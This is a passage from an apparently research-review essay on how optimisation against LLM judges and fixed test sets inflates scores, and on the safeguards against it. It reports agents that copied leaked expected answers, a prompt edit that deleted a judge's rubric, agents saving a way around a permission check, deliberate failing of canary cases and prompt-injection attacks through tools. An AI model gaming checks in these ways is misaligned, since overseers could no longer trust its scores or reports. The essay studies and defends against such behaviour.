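If a system has barely changed, its scores can't have become much more inflated. However, this limit is loose. When scores and performance both range from 0 to 1, M can be as large as 2, and the limit allows inflation of up to 0.62 from choosing between just two drafts.

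A method that moves a system further can be less dangerous than one that barely moves it. Wahi gives an example with three possible outputs, all equally likely at the start and all worthless. The scorer wrongly gives the second output a score of 1 and correctly gives the others 0. One method can shift the probabilities to 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15, a divergence of 0.280. Another can shift them to 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27, a divergence of 0.013. The first method moves the system about twenty times as far, but away from the overrated output, so the proxy gap shrinks from 0.33 to 0.15. The second increases it to 0.40. Distance limits how much inflation is possible, but the actual amount depends on where the scorer's errors are.

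Another of Wahi's examples shows that the effect of repeated selection depends on which outputs the scorer overrates. A system has five possible outputs, with an average true performance of 0.31. One scorer overrates two poor outputs that the system rarely produces. Best-of-*n* then raises performance to a peak of 0.68 with eight drafts. With 100 drafts, performance falls to 0.29, below the starting level, although the average score has risen from 0.30 to 0.95. A different scorer overrates a worthless output that the system already produces half the time, and choosing between just two drafts cuts performance from 0.31 to 0.18. Capping the number of drafts would help with the first scorer but not with the second.

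### Overoptimisation curves

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements of how quality rises and then falls under optimisation. Human judgments are expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model, with 6 billion parameters, to label pairs of answers in place of people. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised answers against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

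They wrote d for the square root of the KL divergence and found that these curves fitted the gold score R:

- For best-of-*n*: R = d(α − βd)
- For reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and the method. In the best-of-*n* curve, α sets how steeply the gold score rises at first, and β sets how quickly that rise slows and reverses. The gold score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The team chose this curve using data from up to 1,000 drafts and then tested its predictions with up to 60,000. Larger proxies had smaller values of β, so optimisation against them could go further before the gold score fell.

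One of their test questions was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among ten drafts, a small proxy scored "A sponge" highest. Among 100 drafts, it scored a sentence about a tornado stirring up debris highest. The selected answer's proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while its gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. Single questions don't follow the average curve closely, and on this one the gold score had recovered by 30,000 drafts.

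If the proxy's errors had been normally distributed and independent of quality, the gold score would have kept rising with the proxy score instead of falling. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data, on which its scores were no longer reliable. For instance, a proxy may learn that longer answers are better and continue to reward length even when extra length no longer improves the answer.

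Reinforcement learning produced far more divergence than best-of-*n* for the same improvement, so Gao and colleagues advise against using divergence to compare methods. When they plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike.

Later research supports the general picture but revises several parts of it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, so these methods have the same problem. Beirami and colleagues' correction means that distances calculated for best-of-*n* are upper limits.

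Khalaf and colleagues showed that, with best-of-*n* and similar methods, true quality may rise and then fall, rise throughout, fall throughout, or fall and then rise. Under their assumptions it changes direction at most once, so if it rises and then falls, a developer can find the best number of drafts by locating the single turning point. This requires measuring true quality, because the proxy score rises in all four cases.

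Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of data behind the scorer, which Gao and colleagues had varied without finding a clean rule. If a scorer has learned from M comparisons and K is the permitted divergence, the achievable gain in quality grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K)).

Once K exceeds about log M, further optimisation has no reliable information left to use. More data helps slowly, since increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only about 40%.

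Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of up to 4 billion and as many as 8,192 drafts per prompt. When the labels had no noise, the rule explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak quality. For the smallest proxy, a curve using log M without the square root fitted about equally well, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth. Both these experiments and those of Gao and colleagues used a reward model as the standard for true quality, so they measure how far a proxy drifts from that model but not how well the model reflects what people want.

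### Reusing the same test questions

Besides the scorer's own errors, a loop that revises a prompt or a model usually adds another source of error, because it measures each version on the same fixed set of test questions. Those questions are only a sample, and some revisions will suit them by luck. The loop keeps these revisions and builds on them, so later versions depend on the test set through the scores it has already produced. Statisticians call this adaptive reuse. It invalidates the usual error margins, which hold only if nobody used the test questions to choose the system.

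Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, show how far this can go in machine-learning competitions, where entrants submit predictions repeatedly and see their score each time. Their "boosting attack" requires no knowledge of the subject:

1. Submit many sets of random yes/no answers.
2. Keep those that score better than 50%.
3. For each question, submit the majority answer among the sets that remain.

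Each set of random answers that scores above 50% matches the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote combines these small advantages. With 4,000 test questions, 500 random submissions are enough to raise the apparent accuracy to roughly 58%, while accuracy on new questions stays at 50%.

Ordinary, honest analysis can have the same effect. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated an analyst with 10,000 variables unrelated to the outcome. The analyst selected the 500 variables that looked most useful, checking each one against a holdout set, and then tested their combined prediction on the same holdout set. The measured accuracy was over 63%, but the true accuracy was 50%.

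One defence is to return less information. If all the feedback a loop gets from the test set fits into k bits, the loop can end up with at most 2ᵏ different systems. The risk of a misleading result is then no worse than if somebody had written down all 2ᵏ systems in advance and tested each one. Short or infrequent answers keep k small.

The Ladder applies this idea to competitions. It reports a new score, rounded to a multiple of a set margin, only if a submission beats the previous best by that margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best. With a margin of two percentage points and a previous best of 86%, submissions that score 85.2%, 87.1% and 87.9% all get the reply "86", while one that scores 88.4% gets "88". Because the best score can rise only a limited number of times, the total information released stays small.

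With full scores, the worst-case error grows as √(k/n), where k is now the number of submissions and n the number of test questions. With the Ladder, it grows at most as the cube root of log(k)/n. Going from 100 to 10,000 submissions multiplies the first by ten and the second by about 1.26. Blum and Hardt also reran a real photo-quality competition with the Ladder, using its 1,785 submissions, and the rankings barely changed. The original competition had shown little overfitting, so the rerun shows that the Ladder did little harm there, but not that it was needed. Blum and Hardt suggest that many analysts already behave somewhat like the Ladder, because they pay attention only to clear improvements.

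Dwork and colleagues' method, Thresholdout, uses two sets of questions, one open to the analyst and one hidden. If a system scores about the same on both, the method returns the open score, which reveals almost nothing about the hidden set. If the scores differ noticeably, it returns the hidden score with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out. In the simulation, Thresholdout prevented the false 63%, and in a second simulation it still let the analyst find variables that predicted the outcome. A simpler version, SparseValidate, gives only yes/no answers and limits how many failures it reports.

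These protections have drawbacks. A developer who uses the Ladder can't tell a slightly better version from a slightly worse one and doesn't learn which questions failed. Thresholdout's answers could be off by up to four percentage points in the experiments, and a larger budget requires more hidden questions. Dwork and colleagues also used looser settings than their proof requires, because the proven ones are too demanding to use directly. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) adds that the number of questions the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts an entrant controls. A team that runs ten separate loops against the same questions is in a similar position to an entrant with ten accounts.

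Safety loops often return the scorer's written reasons for each answer, which makes revision more efficient but reveals far more than a single number would. A team can still use written reasons on its working questions if it keeps a separate set of questions and limits feedback on them with a mechanism like the Ladder.

However, all these guarantees concern the average score that the same scorer would give on new questions of the same kind. They protect against fitting a system to a sample of questions, but can't repair a scorer that measures the wrong thing. If a scorer gives points for a useless warning phrase, a system that adds the phrase will score higher on new questions too, and the Ladder would correctly report the higher score. Wahi therefore distinguishes two kinds of independence. New questions rated by the same scorer can expose a system that has memorised the old ones, but not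 a shortcut that works on every question. A second scorer can expose that shortcut, provided it doesn't share the first one's bias.

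## Revising an answer until the scorer approves

Best-of-*n* uses a scorer only to choose among finished drafts. Many systems also send the scorer's comments back to the model, which then rewrites its answer, as in the medical loop. The model's weights and standing instructions stay the same, so any improvement has to be in the text itself. Researchers can check for it directly by asking raters who had no part in the revision to compare the first version with the last.

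### Early experiments with essays and tweets

In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) ran this kind of check on 23 personal essays that people had written for college applications. One copy of a language model, the judge, rated each essay from 1 to 10 on grammar and punctuation, depth, detail and style, gave an overall score and suggested improvements. Another copy of the same model, the author, rewrote the essay using those comments. The loop ran for five revisions, with GPT-3.5 in one set of runs and GPT-4 in another.

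The researchers also varied how much of the history each copy received. The author and the judge each got either one or three previous rounds, which made four settings. Each model produced 92 chains of six essays, 23 in each setting.

Three people from a pool of 23 graded each essay using the same rubric as the judge. The team had recruited raters with a background in the humanities and tested them on essays of known quality. No rater received two essays from the same chain, so earlier versions couldn't influence their grades. The same language model also graded each essay as an "offline" judge, which didn't see the history or affect the loop.

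With GPT-3.5, the judge in the loop and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores. Over the revisions, the judge's scores rose well above the human ratings and then levelled off, while the human ratings stalled and then fell at the last revision. The offline judge's scores stayed close to the human ratings. GPT-4's scores in the loop were also higher than the human ratings, but the two diverged less because the human ratings also rose in the later revisions.

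Grammar and punctuation was the only category in which scores from both GPT-3.5 and the human raters kept rising. One published chain of revisions illustrates what happened in the other categories. The first revision mostly replaced phrases with synonyms, yet the judge's score for detail rose from 5 to 8. Two rounds later, the author returned the essay unchanged and the score fell from 9 to 7, so chance also had a large effect on single scores.

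Pan and colleagues suggest that the author and the judge share the same weaknesses, so the revisions gradually produce text that both misjudge. The offline judge's results count against a simple version of this explanation, because the offline judge was the same model and should have misjudged such text too.

The history seems to have mattered. The gap between the judge and the human raters was clear when author and judge received the same number of previous rounds, and it was larger with three rounds than with one. When they received different numbers, the gap was not statistically significant, although 23 essays are too few to rule out a gap. Perhaps a judge raises its score when it can tell that the author has followed its advice, but this wouldn't explain why unequal histories helped. Rescoring the final answer with a fresh copy of the judge would have exposed most of the inflation here,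 but not errors that the judge makes without any history, such as a preference for apologies.

Another 2024 study, *Feedback Loops with Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* by Alexander Pan and colleagues, looked at side effects. As Jane Pan and colleagues describe it, a loop rewrote tweets to attract more engagement from simulated users, and the tweets also became more toxic. A second rater using the same rubric could reveal the essay judge's errors but not this harm, because the engagement score did not account for toxicity.

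### What happens when the judge lacks part of the task

A judge can also give bad advice because it lacks information. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives the example of a user who asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The system retrieved three passages and answered that they didn't give the cost. This answer looked careful, and a judge that saw only the answer found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When the judge also saw the passages, it flagged the answer, because one passage gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

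Kumar and colleagues then tested what happens when a model acts on such a judge's comments. Their main experiment used requests with constraints that a program can check, such as a word limit or a required keyword. Two fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-14B, wrote 1,080 responses subject to 1,664 constraints. Each model then revised its own responses once under several conditions:

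- A "blind" judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, received the response but not the instruction, and listed what it thought was wrong.
- An "informed" judge, the same model, received the instruction as well.
- The checking program supplied a perfect list of the constraints that the response had failed.
- In the revise-only control, the model was simply told to revise, with no comments on its response.

The model that revised the response had the original instruction in every condition. Kumar and colleagues scored the results with the checking program instead of a judge, because a judge with the same errors as the feedback judge would have counted those errors as improvements.

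They repeated the experiment on questions that require background documents and on arithmetic problems. The table gives the percentage of constraints met or answers correct.

| Condition | Instruction following | Question answering | Arithmetic |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before revision | 84 | 77 | 88 |
| Blind judge | 70 | 73 | 85 |
| Informed judge | 88 | 78 | 86 |
| Told only to revise | 87 | 74 | 69 |
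| Perfect report | 90 | 81 | 91 |

On instruction following, the blind judge's feedback was worse than none. Models that were told only to revise repaired 98 constraints and broke 56. With the blind judge's comments, they repaired 90 but broke 331. The judge had wrongly reported 185 of those 331 as errors. For example, if a user asks for text without capital letters, a judge without access to that request may report the missing capitals as a mistake, and correcting them breaks the constraint. The models broke the other 146, which the judge hadn't mentioned, while editing something else.

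A simple formula shows why breakage matters so much. Let *q* be the share of requirements that a response already meets, *f* the share of unmet requirements that revision repairs, and *b* the share of met requirements that it breaks. Then

change in the share met = (1 − q)f − qb.

Here the original answers met about 84% of the requirements (*q*). With the blind judge, revision fixed about 34% of the unmet requirements (*f*) and broke about 24% of the met ones (*b*), compared with 37% and 4% in the revise-only control. Revision helps only if *b*/*f* is below (1 − *q*)/*q*, which is about 0.19 here. If a system already meets 99% of its requirements, the limit is about 0.01, so a loop that revises the answers of a mostly safe system can do more harm than good even if it rarely breaks anything.

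On a subset of 300 responses, each round of feedback from the blind judge lowered the share of constraints met, from 85.1% to 73.1%, 70.6% and then 68.3%. Over three rounds, the share rose to 89.9% with revision alone, about 92.6% with the informed judge and 93.1% with the perfect list. The informed judge's result came from pooling three sets of comments in each round. With a single set, the final share was 87.4%, lower than with revision alone. After one round, the informed judge had no clear advantage over revision alone.

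Developers may rarely hide the whole instruction from a judge, so Kumar and colleagues also tested a judge that received the user's request without its constraints, as if those were in a system prompt that the judge didn't receive. The share of constraints met still fell by 8.0 points, and by 8.0 and 8.4 points in two repeat runs. A safety judge could be in this position if it checks answers against a general policy but doesn't receive a product's special rules.

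The results on the other datasets show that a comparison without the revise-only control can be misleading. On question answering, accuracy fell from 77% to 73% with a blind judge that received the question but not the background documents. Accuracy also fell to 74% when the model was only told to revise, so most of the loss may have come from revising rather than from the judge.

On arithmetic, revision alone was the most harmful condition, making 69 of 265 correct solutions wrong and correcting only 11 wrong ones. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a model can check its response by rereading the instruction, but has nothing new to consult after finishing a calculation.

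The conditions also differed in how many answers they changed. The revise-only control rewrote every answer, while a judge left an answer alone if it found no defect. A judge thus contributes both by choosing which answers to revise and by suggesting how to revise them. On question answering and arithmetic, the perfect report identified only which answers were wrong, not why, and results still improved by three or four points, partly because it left correct answers unchanged.

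The harm from missing information was similar with a second judge, Claude Haiku 4.5. Its blind version lowered results on all three datasets, by 9.2, 7.3 and 3.7 points, although the last drop could be due to chance. Its informed version raised them by 7.1, 15.7 and 5.7 points, much more than Gemini's did on the last two, so the benefit of informed feedback depended heavily on the judge. The revising models were small and are now old. Stronger ones might reject more of a judge's wrong complaints, since they still have the instruction.

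### Safety feedback that a program can check

For some hazards, a safety scorer can give feedback almost as exact as a perfect list of failed constraints. Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SENTINEL*, tested this with language models that control simulated household robots. They wrote safety rules in temporal logic, a notation for what must always hold or must eventually happen. One rule amounts to

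always not (microwave on and metal inside).

A program runs the robot's plan in the simulator, checks the resulting states against the rules, and returns any sequence of actions that breaks a rule. Anyone can replay this counterexample to confirm the violation.

The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.7 up to three rounds of feedback, from this program or from another copy of the model acting as a judge. The share of safe runs rose by 10.8 percentage points with the program and 5.2 with the judge. The share of runs that were both safe and successful rose by 14.6 and 8.5 points. Task success improved by similar amounts, 11.3 and 12.3 points, so the program's larger safety gain didn't come from Claude doing much less of the task.

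In one test, a metal spoon was already in the microwave when the robot was told to heat food. The plans revised with the judge's feedback left the spoon there in all three rounds, while the plan revised with the program's feedback moved it to the counter in the second round.

The judge correctly labelled 95% of the safe runs but missed nearly 83% of the unsafe ones, either calling them safe or identifying the wrong hazard. The blind judge had the opposite problem and caused damage by reporting errors that weren't there.

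The comparison somewhat favours the program, because the same rules guided the revisions and measured their success. Hazards without a rule could have become more common without affecting the result. However, the rules describe concrete dangers, and removing metal from a microwave before switching it on makes a plan safer by any reasonable standard. The contribution of the judge's comments to its 5.2-point gain is less clear, because Zhan and colleagues did not compare them with a simple request to try again. The judge missed many hazards, so the extra attempts may account for part of that gain.

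### When less informative feedback raises the safety score

The safety gains that Zhao and colleagues found with corrupted forecasts came from a guardrail that blocks an action if it forecasts too much risk. The guardrail then returns an explanation, and the agent proposes another action. The researchers kept the guardrail and changed the content of its feedback.

The safety score for digital office tasks starts at 100 and loses points when an agent oversteps limits on tools, data or information sharing. The table lists this score first and the task-completion score second.

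| Feedback | Qwen3.5-27B | GLM-5.3-Flash | Gemini-3.7-Flash |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No guardrail | 76.8 / 83.6 | 64.4 / 85.7 | 69.5 / 88.1 |
| Informative forecast | 85.1 / 82.4 | 74.5 / 77.3 | 72.2 / 88.2 |
| Inverted forecast | 90.1 / 13.7 | 87.4 / 19.8 | 100.0 / 4.7 |
| Result of a trial run | 84.7 / 78.3 | 73.8 / 78.6 | 82.4 / 89.7 |

The inverted forecast labels risky actions safe and safe actions risky. With it, all three agents got their highest safety scores, including a perfect 100 for Gemini, but completed almost none of their work. This is probably because most proposed actions are harmless, so the inverted guardrail blocks most of them, and an agent that does little has few chances to break a rule. A team choosing a guardrail by safety score alone would have picked the inverted one.

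The researchers also tried empty feedback, which removed the explanation and the suggested actions. With GLM, safety rose above its level with informative feedback, but task completion fell. With Gemini, both fell. With Qwen, replacing the explanation with irrelevant text raised safety by 3.5 points and lowered task completion by 10.5.

The forecasts may still have been useful, because empty and irrelevant feedback both kept the forecast's verdict on whether the action was risky. The guardrail could still block actions for the right reasons, but the agent didn't learn what was wrong. This suggests that blocking produced much of the safety gain, while the explanation mainly helped the agent find another way to finish its task.

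Results from an advice-only version of the guardrail support the same conclusion. Agents could ask for a forecast and could ignore it, and the safety score changed by −3.4 to +2.6 points across four models. After asking, agents changed their next action about nine times in ten, but at most a fifth of the recorded outcomes were corrections from unsafe to safe. A change in behaviour after feedback is therefore weak evidence that the feedback worked.

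In the trial-run condition, the guardrail tested each action in a separate copy of the environment and reported what happened. This raised Gemini's safety by about 10 points compared with a forecast, and slightly raised its task completion. The other two agents were no safer than with a forecast; an accurate report about one action doesn't prevent a violation several steps later.

One case from a household simulation shows how persistence can get a dangerous action approved. An agent had to pour water from a kettle into a mug beside a live power strip. The guardrail blocked the action and advised switching off the strip, but the simulator didn't allow that. The agent then proposed pouring again. Although the strip was still live, the forecast now put the risk at 0.45, below the limit of 0.7, so the action went ahead and failed the safety check.

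Feedback can also preserve the useful part of a task when an attack affects only some of it. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, tested agents whose tools returned text containing hidden malicious instructions. They placed two guards in the same revision loop. One was trained to rate the risk of each step, and the other to explain the problem and choose whether to refuse the task or revise the plan.

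With an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, attacks succeeded 88.7% of the time without a guard, 4.0% with the first guard and 6.1% with the second. The agent completed its legitimate task 36.4%, 13.2% and 81.3% of the time, respectively. The first guard was slightly better at stopping attacks, but the second left the agent far more useful. With GPT-5.1, the trade-off was less favourable to the second guard, which raised task success from 52.3% to 72.8% compared with the first but also raised the attack success rate from 3.5% to 11.4%. The guards differed in training and options, so we can't tell from Sun and colleagues' results how much of the difference came from the wording of the feedback.

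### When revision helps

A judge needs the material that determines whether an answer is acceptable, such as the instruction, the relevant policy, the documents behind the answer and any tool results. It may not need all of it. When Kumar and colleagues gave a judge only the 11% of a source most relevant to the claims in an answer, it found 98% as many errors as with the full source, though it raised slightly more false alarms. Providing a document from a different question, instead of no document, increased false complaints from 12.4 to 20.9 per correct answer.

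The judge's complaints also have to be correct, because a false alarm does more damage in a revision loop than in a filter. If a filter wrongly withholds a good answer, a person can release it later, but a revision loop changes the answer to remove a fault that isn't there. Acting only on the blind judge's most serious complaint reduced the loss on instruction following from 10.1 to 3.8 points. Giving the model only a score avoids false complaints about particular details, but it gives the model nothing specific to correct. With an informed judge, a score alone raised results by 3.6 points, less than the 5.9 from revision alone.

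Kumar and colleagues found that the most accurate reports generally led to the largest gains. They noticed this only after a different prediction had failed, and their follow-up tests compared just three conditions on each dataset, one of them the perfect report. Accuracy is therefore a plausible explanation, but the experiments don't show exactly how much it matters. The way correct advice is presented may also matter. *Feedback as an Interface* (2026) varied the amount of detail in a judge's feedback while keeping the score, main complaint and recommendation the same. Compact feedback did less damage to translations than detailed feedback.

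Even complete and correct feedback helps only if the model can act on it. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models up to eight revisions to meet requirements such as an exact word count. After each attempt, a program listed every remaining error. Average success ranged from 17.4% for a very small model to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and Claude Opus 5 reached 99.0%.

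Model size alone didn't explain the differences. Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 75.8% of the time, while the much larger Qwen3 32B succeeded only 56.0% of the time. When models failed, they often repeated an earlier draft word for word. The strongest models can follow exact feedback very reliably, but a developer who uses a small model to save money can't assume the same. Few safety requirements are as easy to state and check as a word count, so success rates for safety revisions are probably lower.

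The revise-only control separates the effect of feedback from the effect of trying again:

**gain from the loop = gain from another attempt + gain from the feedback**

In *Vibe Patenting*, Koike-Akino, Blaykhman and colleagues (2026) compared revision with and without a judge's comments, using a system that drafts patent applications. After four rounds with comments, a fast version's score rose from 5.43 to 6.71 on a ten-point scale. Without comments, it reached 6.33, so about 70% of the gain came from revision alone. For a version that spent longer reasoning, the share was about half.

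The rest of the gain could still be score inflation, because the judge that wrote the comments also gave the final scores. When a patent attorney independently rated 22 drafts, the judge's overall scores were on average 1.85 points higher than the attorney's. A constant difference would cancel out of the gain, but the judge's ratings of the patent claims, which define what a patent protects, correlated only 0.10 with the attorney's. A higher score for the claims is therefore weak evidence of a better patent.

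Feedback from one scorer can also raise the scores given by another. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), one round of a judge's advice on medical questions raised the average score from a separate grader in all eight settings, by 1.1 to 22.8 points. The study compared the revised answers with the unrevised ones, so it supports a gain from the whole loop but doesn't separate the effect of the judge's advice from that of a second attempt.

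The control must include as many attempts as the feedback loop. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), a model revised its answers once without feedback and then again using a user's comments. A judge preferred these answers to ones revised only once. But when the comparison answers also got a second revision without feedback, the judge preferred those. The judge may have valued general polish more than fixing the user's complaint, since the study deliberately used cases where the first revision had left the complaint unresolved. A fair control for a safety loop would also revise the same answers, or at least the same number of them. Otherwise, a scorer could seem to give good advice when it mainly helped by leaving most answers unrevised.

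## Prompts and agents that are tuned to a scorer

A revised prompt or stored procedure stays in use, unlike a revised answer, so one bad revision can affect every later case. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two coding agents that find the same way around a permission check. One uses it once and doesn't save it. The other saves it as a skill, gets a high score for finishing the task, and uses the skill again in later work. A model trained on records of that work could learn the shortcut.

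Keeping revisions also makes good ones more valuable, since a correct rule added once improves every case it covers.

### One round of prompt optimisation

Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes loops that he ran over several months to improve prompts for contract analysis, legal compliance review and code-quality assessment. The design he settled on uses four language-model agents. An orchestrator runs the tests and edits the prompt, while the other three only receive and return text. A round goes as follows:

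1. The orchestrator runs the system on a set of test cases and records the failures.
2. A critic receives the current prompt and the failed cases and explains what went wrong. It may not suggest new wording.
3. An optimiser reads the diagnosis and drafts a small edit to the prompt.
4. Fixed mechanical checks reject the edit if it breaks a rule, such as a limit on the number of changes.
5. A judge, which Wahi calls the Teacher, reads the edit and rates whether it is general, well structured, concise and possible to carry out.
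6. If the edit passes, the orchestrator applies it and runs the tests again.

Let S be the current prompt, S + p the prompt with the edit, and R the pass rate on the working cases. The orchestrator keeps the edit if

R(S + p) ≥ R(S).

If the pass rate falls, the optimiser can try to repair the edit, and after three failed attempts the orchestrator restores the old prompt.

Because the rule accepts ties, it also keeps edits that have no measurable effect. Most of Wahi's test suites have fewer than 20 cases, so a single case is worth more than five percentage points and many small effects don't show up. Over many rounds, a prompt can therefore collect instructions that nobody has shown to be useful.

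### Higher scores without better work

In an early prototype, a loop edited a judge's prompt to bring the judge's 1-to-5 ratings of codebases closer to those of human experts. One edit replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge then wrote prose instead of ratings, and the program that read its output filled in a 3 wherever a rating was missing. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points, so the loop selected the prompt with no rubric as the best candidate, and only a manual check caught the mistake.

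For example, suppose experts rate three codebases 2, 3 and 4. A judge that rates them 3, 4 and 5 ranks them perfectly but has an average error of 1. A program that always returns 3 has a lower average error, 0.67, even though it can't distinguish good code from bad.

In other early runs, agents could open files left over from previous tests, including the expected answers. They copied those answers and passed all 47 cases in a contract-analysis suite. When Wahi removed the files and the agents' tools, the same system passed 68.1%. Across six suites, runs with access to the answers scored 100%, while clean runs scored between 35.3% and 88.9%. The perfect scores did not measure the agents' ability, though some of the difference may come from removing the tools, since Wahi had to add an instruction to stop agents from trying to call tools they no longer had.

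One loop raised a score through wording alone. The system explained its verdicts on contract clauses, and a judge compared each explanation with a human reviewer's. An edit made every explanation open with a fixed passage full of terms that the judge favoured. The share of accepted explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system became no better at finding defects. This is coaching, like the useless warning phrase in the worked example. The starting score was probably too low, because the judge had also rejected correct explanations that lacked a standard phrase. None of the suites Wahi lists has a case count that could produce both percentages, so the two measurements may not cover the same explanations.

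Errors in the reference answers can also end up in a prompt. A fault in Wahi's data pipeline marked some unacceptable clauses as acceptable. In one case, the system correctly reported that an agreement lacked mandatory tax clauses, but the wrong label made the report look like a false alarm, so the loop deleted the tax rules from the prompt. This removed the check from every later contract, whereas in a one-off test the wrong label would only have made one correct answer count as a mistake.

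A judge can also fit its test cases too closely. After tuning on 15 code directories, one judge matched the reference rating on 80% of them but on only 51.9% of the full set of 54. It therefore matched about 16 of the 39 directories it was not tuned on. Part of the drop may come from the labels, because engineers rated the first 15 directories and a model tuned to their ratings labelled the rest.

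Wahi tried to improve this judge by rewriting its rubric four times. The original rubric produced 25 matches out of 54, and the rewritten ones produced 23 to 25. Requiring the judge to give its reasons before its rating, with no change to the rubric, produced 28. Repeating a test usually changed the result by at most one case, so this improvement, though small, is probably real.

All these examples come from one developer's private systems, which used models from a single family. The ten test suites had 9 to 100 cases each, and nearly all the results come from single runs. The examples show that these failures happen in working systems, but not how often.

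### Safeguards in the loop

Wahi's later design separates roles so that no agent can both propose an edit and apply it. The critic, optimiser and Teacher can't open files, so they can't find the expected answers. The system under test runs in a clean environment so that it can't find them either.

The Teacher can't approve an edit that a mechanical check has rejected. One check confirms that the edited prompt still asks for output in the required format. Others limit the number of edits and examples, or look for instructions to read files or run commands.

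Over about 50 rounds, Wahi recorded 13 rejections or reversals. Six were edits that the Teacher had approved but that lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. The Teacher only reads the text of an edit, which is a poor guide to how the system will behave. The total somewhat overstates what the safeguards achieved, because it includes the deleted rubric, which a person caught after the loop had selected it. It also includes two edits that broke a limit on examples stricter than the one in the optimiser's instructions.

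To guard against memorisation, the orchestrator sets some cases aside at the start and never shows them to the agents that write or review edits. It reports only the pass rate on these held-out cases, and it warns if the working score rises while the held-out score doesn't. In Wahi's largest suite, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on 81 working cases and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases. He considers this his only result that supports a claim of generalisation. The result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of how large the real gain was. A rise of 10.5 points is only two cases out of 19, and the same kind of judge scored both sets, so a shortcut that worked on that judge would have raised both scores.

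The Teacher also looks for signs of memorisation in the edit itself, such as runs of about ten words copied from a test case. A rule that fits only the test cases is harder to recognise, because it can have the same wording as a sound one. For example, a limit on contract length should hold for new contracts if it comes from a professional standard, but it might fail if the optimiser inferred it from three test cases that happened to exceed it.

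The last safeguard came from a faulty test case. It required the system to report a full stop in a standard introduction as a serious violation, which no genuine analysis would do. The agents that copied expected answers passed it, which exposed them. Wahi now puts such impossible cases, which he calls canary cases, into his test suites on purpose, so that a perfect score triggers an investigation. Canary cases can reveal that answers have leaked even if nobody knows how. But they don't detect a system that has learned which words a judge scores highly, and an agent could avoid detection by failing them deliberately.

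The loop can also fit its edits to the Teacher. If the Teacher rejects a draft, the optimiser gets the Teacher's objections and can try again up to three times. A draft that passes on the third attempt may be better, or it may just suit the Teacher better. Wahi limits the number of attempts partly for this reason.

In the one run for which Wahi recorded full costs, running the tests used about 3,000 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) as diagnosing the failures and writing and reviewing the edit. This gives developers a financial reason to keep test sets small, but real gains are harder to recognise with small sets.

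### Code agents on tasks they could not see

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a 2026 workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICLR, provides larger-scale evidence from thousands of runs with three frontier models in five agent configurations. The agents repeatedly rewrote code to improve its results on visible tasks. The researchers then tested the code on tasks the agents never saw.

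The study covered speeding up programs for graphics processors (Kernel-Bench) and improving algorithms (ALE-Bench). The visible score rose without any gain on the hidden tasks in 73.8% of the Kernel-Bench optimisations and 46.8% of those on ALE-Bench. The share of such cases grew with the length of the run, from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. This fits the pattern in best-of-*n*, where more selection gives more chances to exploit the scorer's errors.

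These percentages are shares of runs and don't measure how much scores were inflated. A run with a large visible gain and a tiny hidden one isn't counted, even though most of its visible gain may be inflation. On the other hand, chance could hide a small real improvement on the hidden tasks. The tasks also measure code performance, not safety, so the rates may not carry over to safety scorers.

Making agents review their own work, either at random or after a sudden jump in the visible score, lowered the rate of false gains on Kernel-Bench by about 17 to 19 points in some settings. Self-review had no consistent effect on ALE-Bench and sometimes made the problem worse, so it can't replace tests that the agent doesn't see.

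### Automated research that makes models safer

Loops of this kind can also produce gains that hold up on other tests. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to develop training methods for smaller models. The methods addressed ten problems, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users' mistaken beliefs) and prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it processes. For each problem, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, reading earlier research, proposing methods and sharing their results. Each method could train a model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.

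The agents optimised a combined score on three to five benchmarks per problem. Each benchmark score runs from 0 to 1, and the researchers calculated how much of the remaining room for improvement a method had used:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

They combined these shares with a geometric mean, which multiplies the *k* shares and takes the *k*th root, so a method can't score well by exploiting a single benchmark. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 1% on a third, the average is 54%, but the geometric mean is 19%. If it closes none of the gap on one benchmark, the geometric mean is zero.

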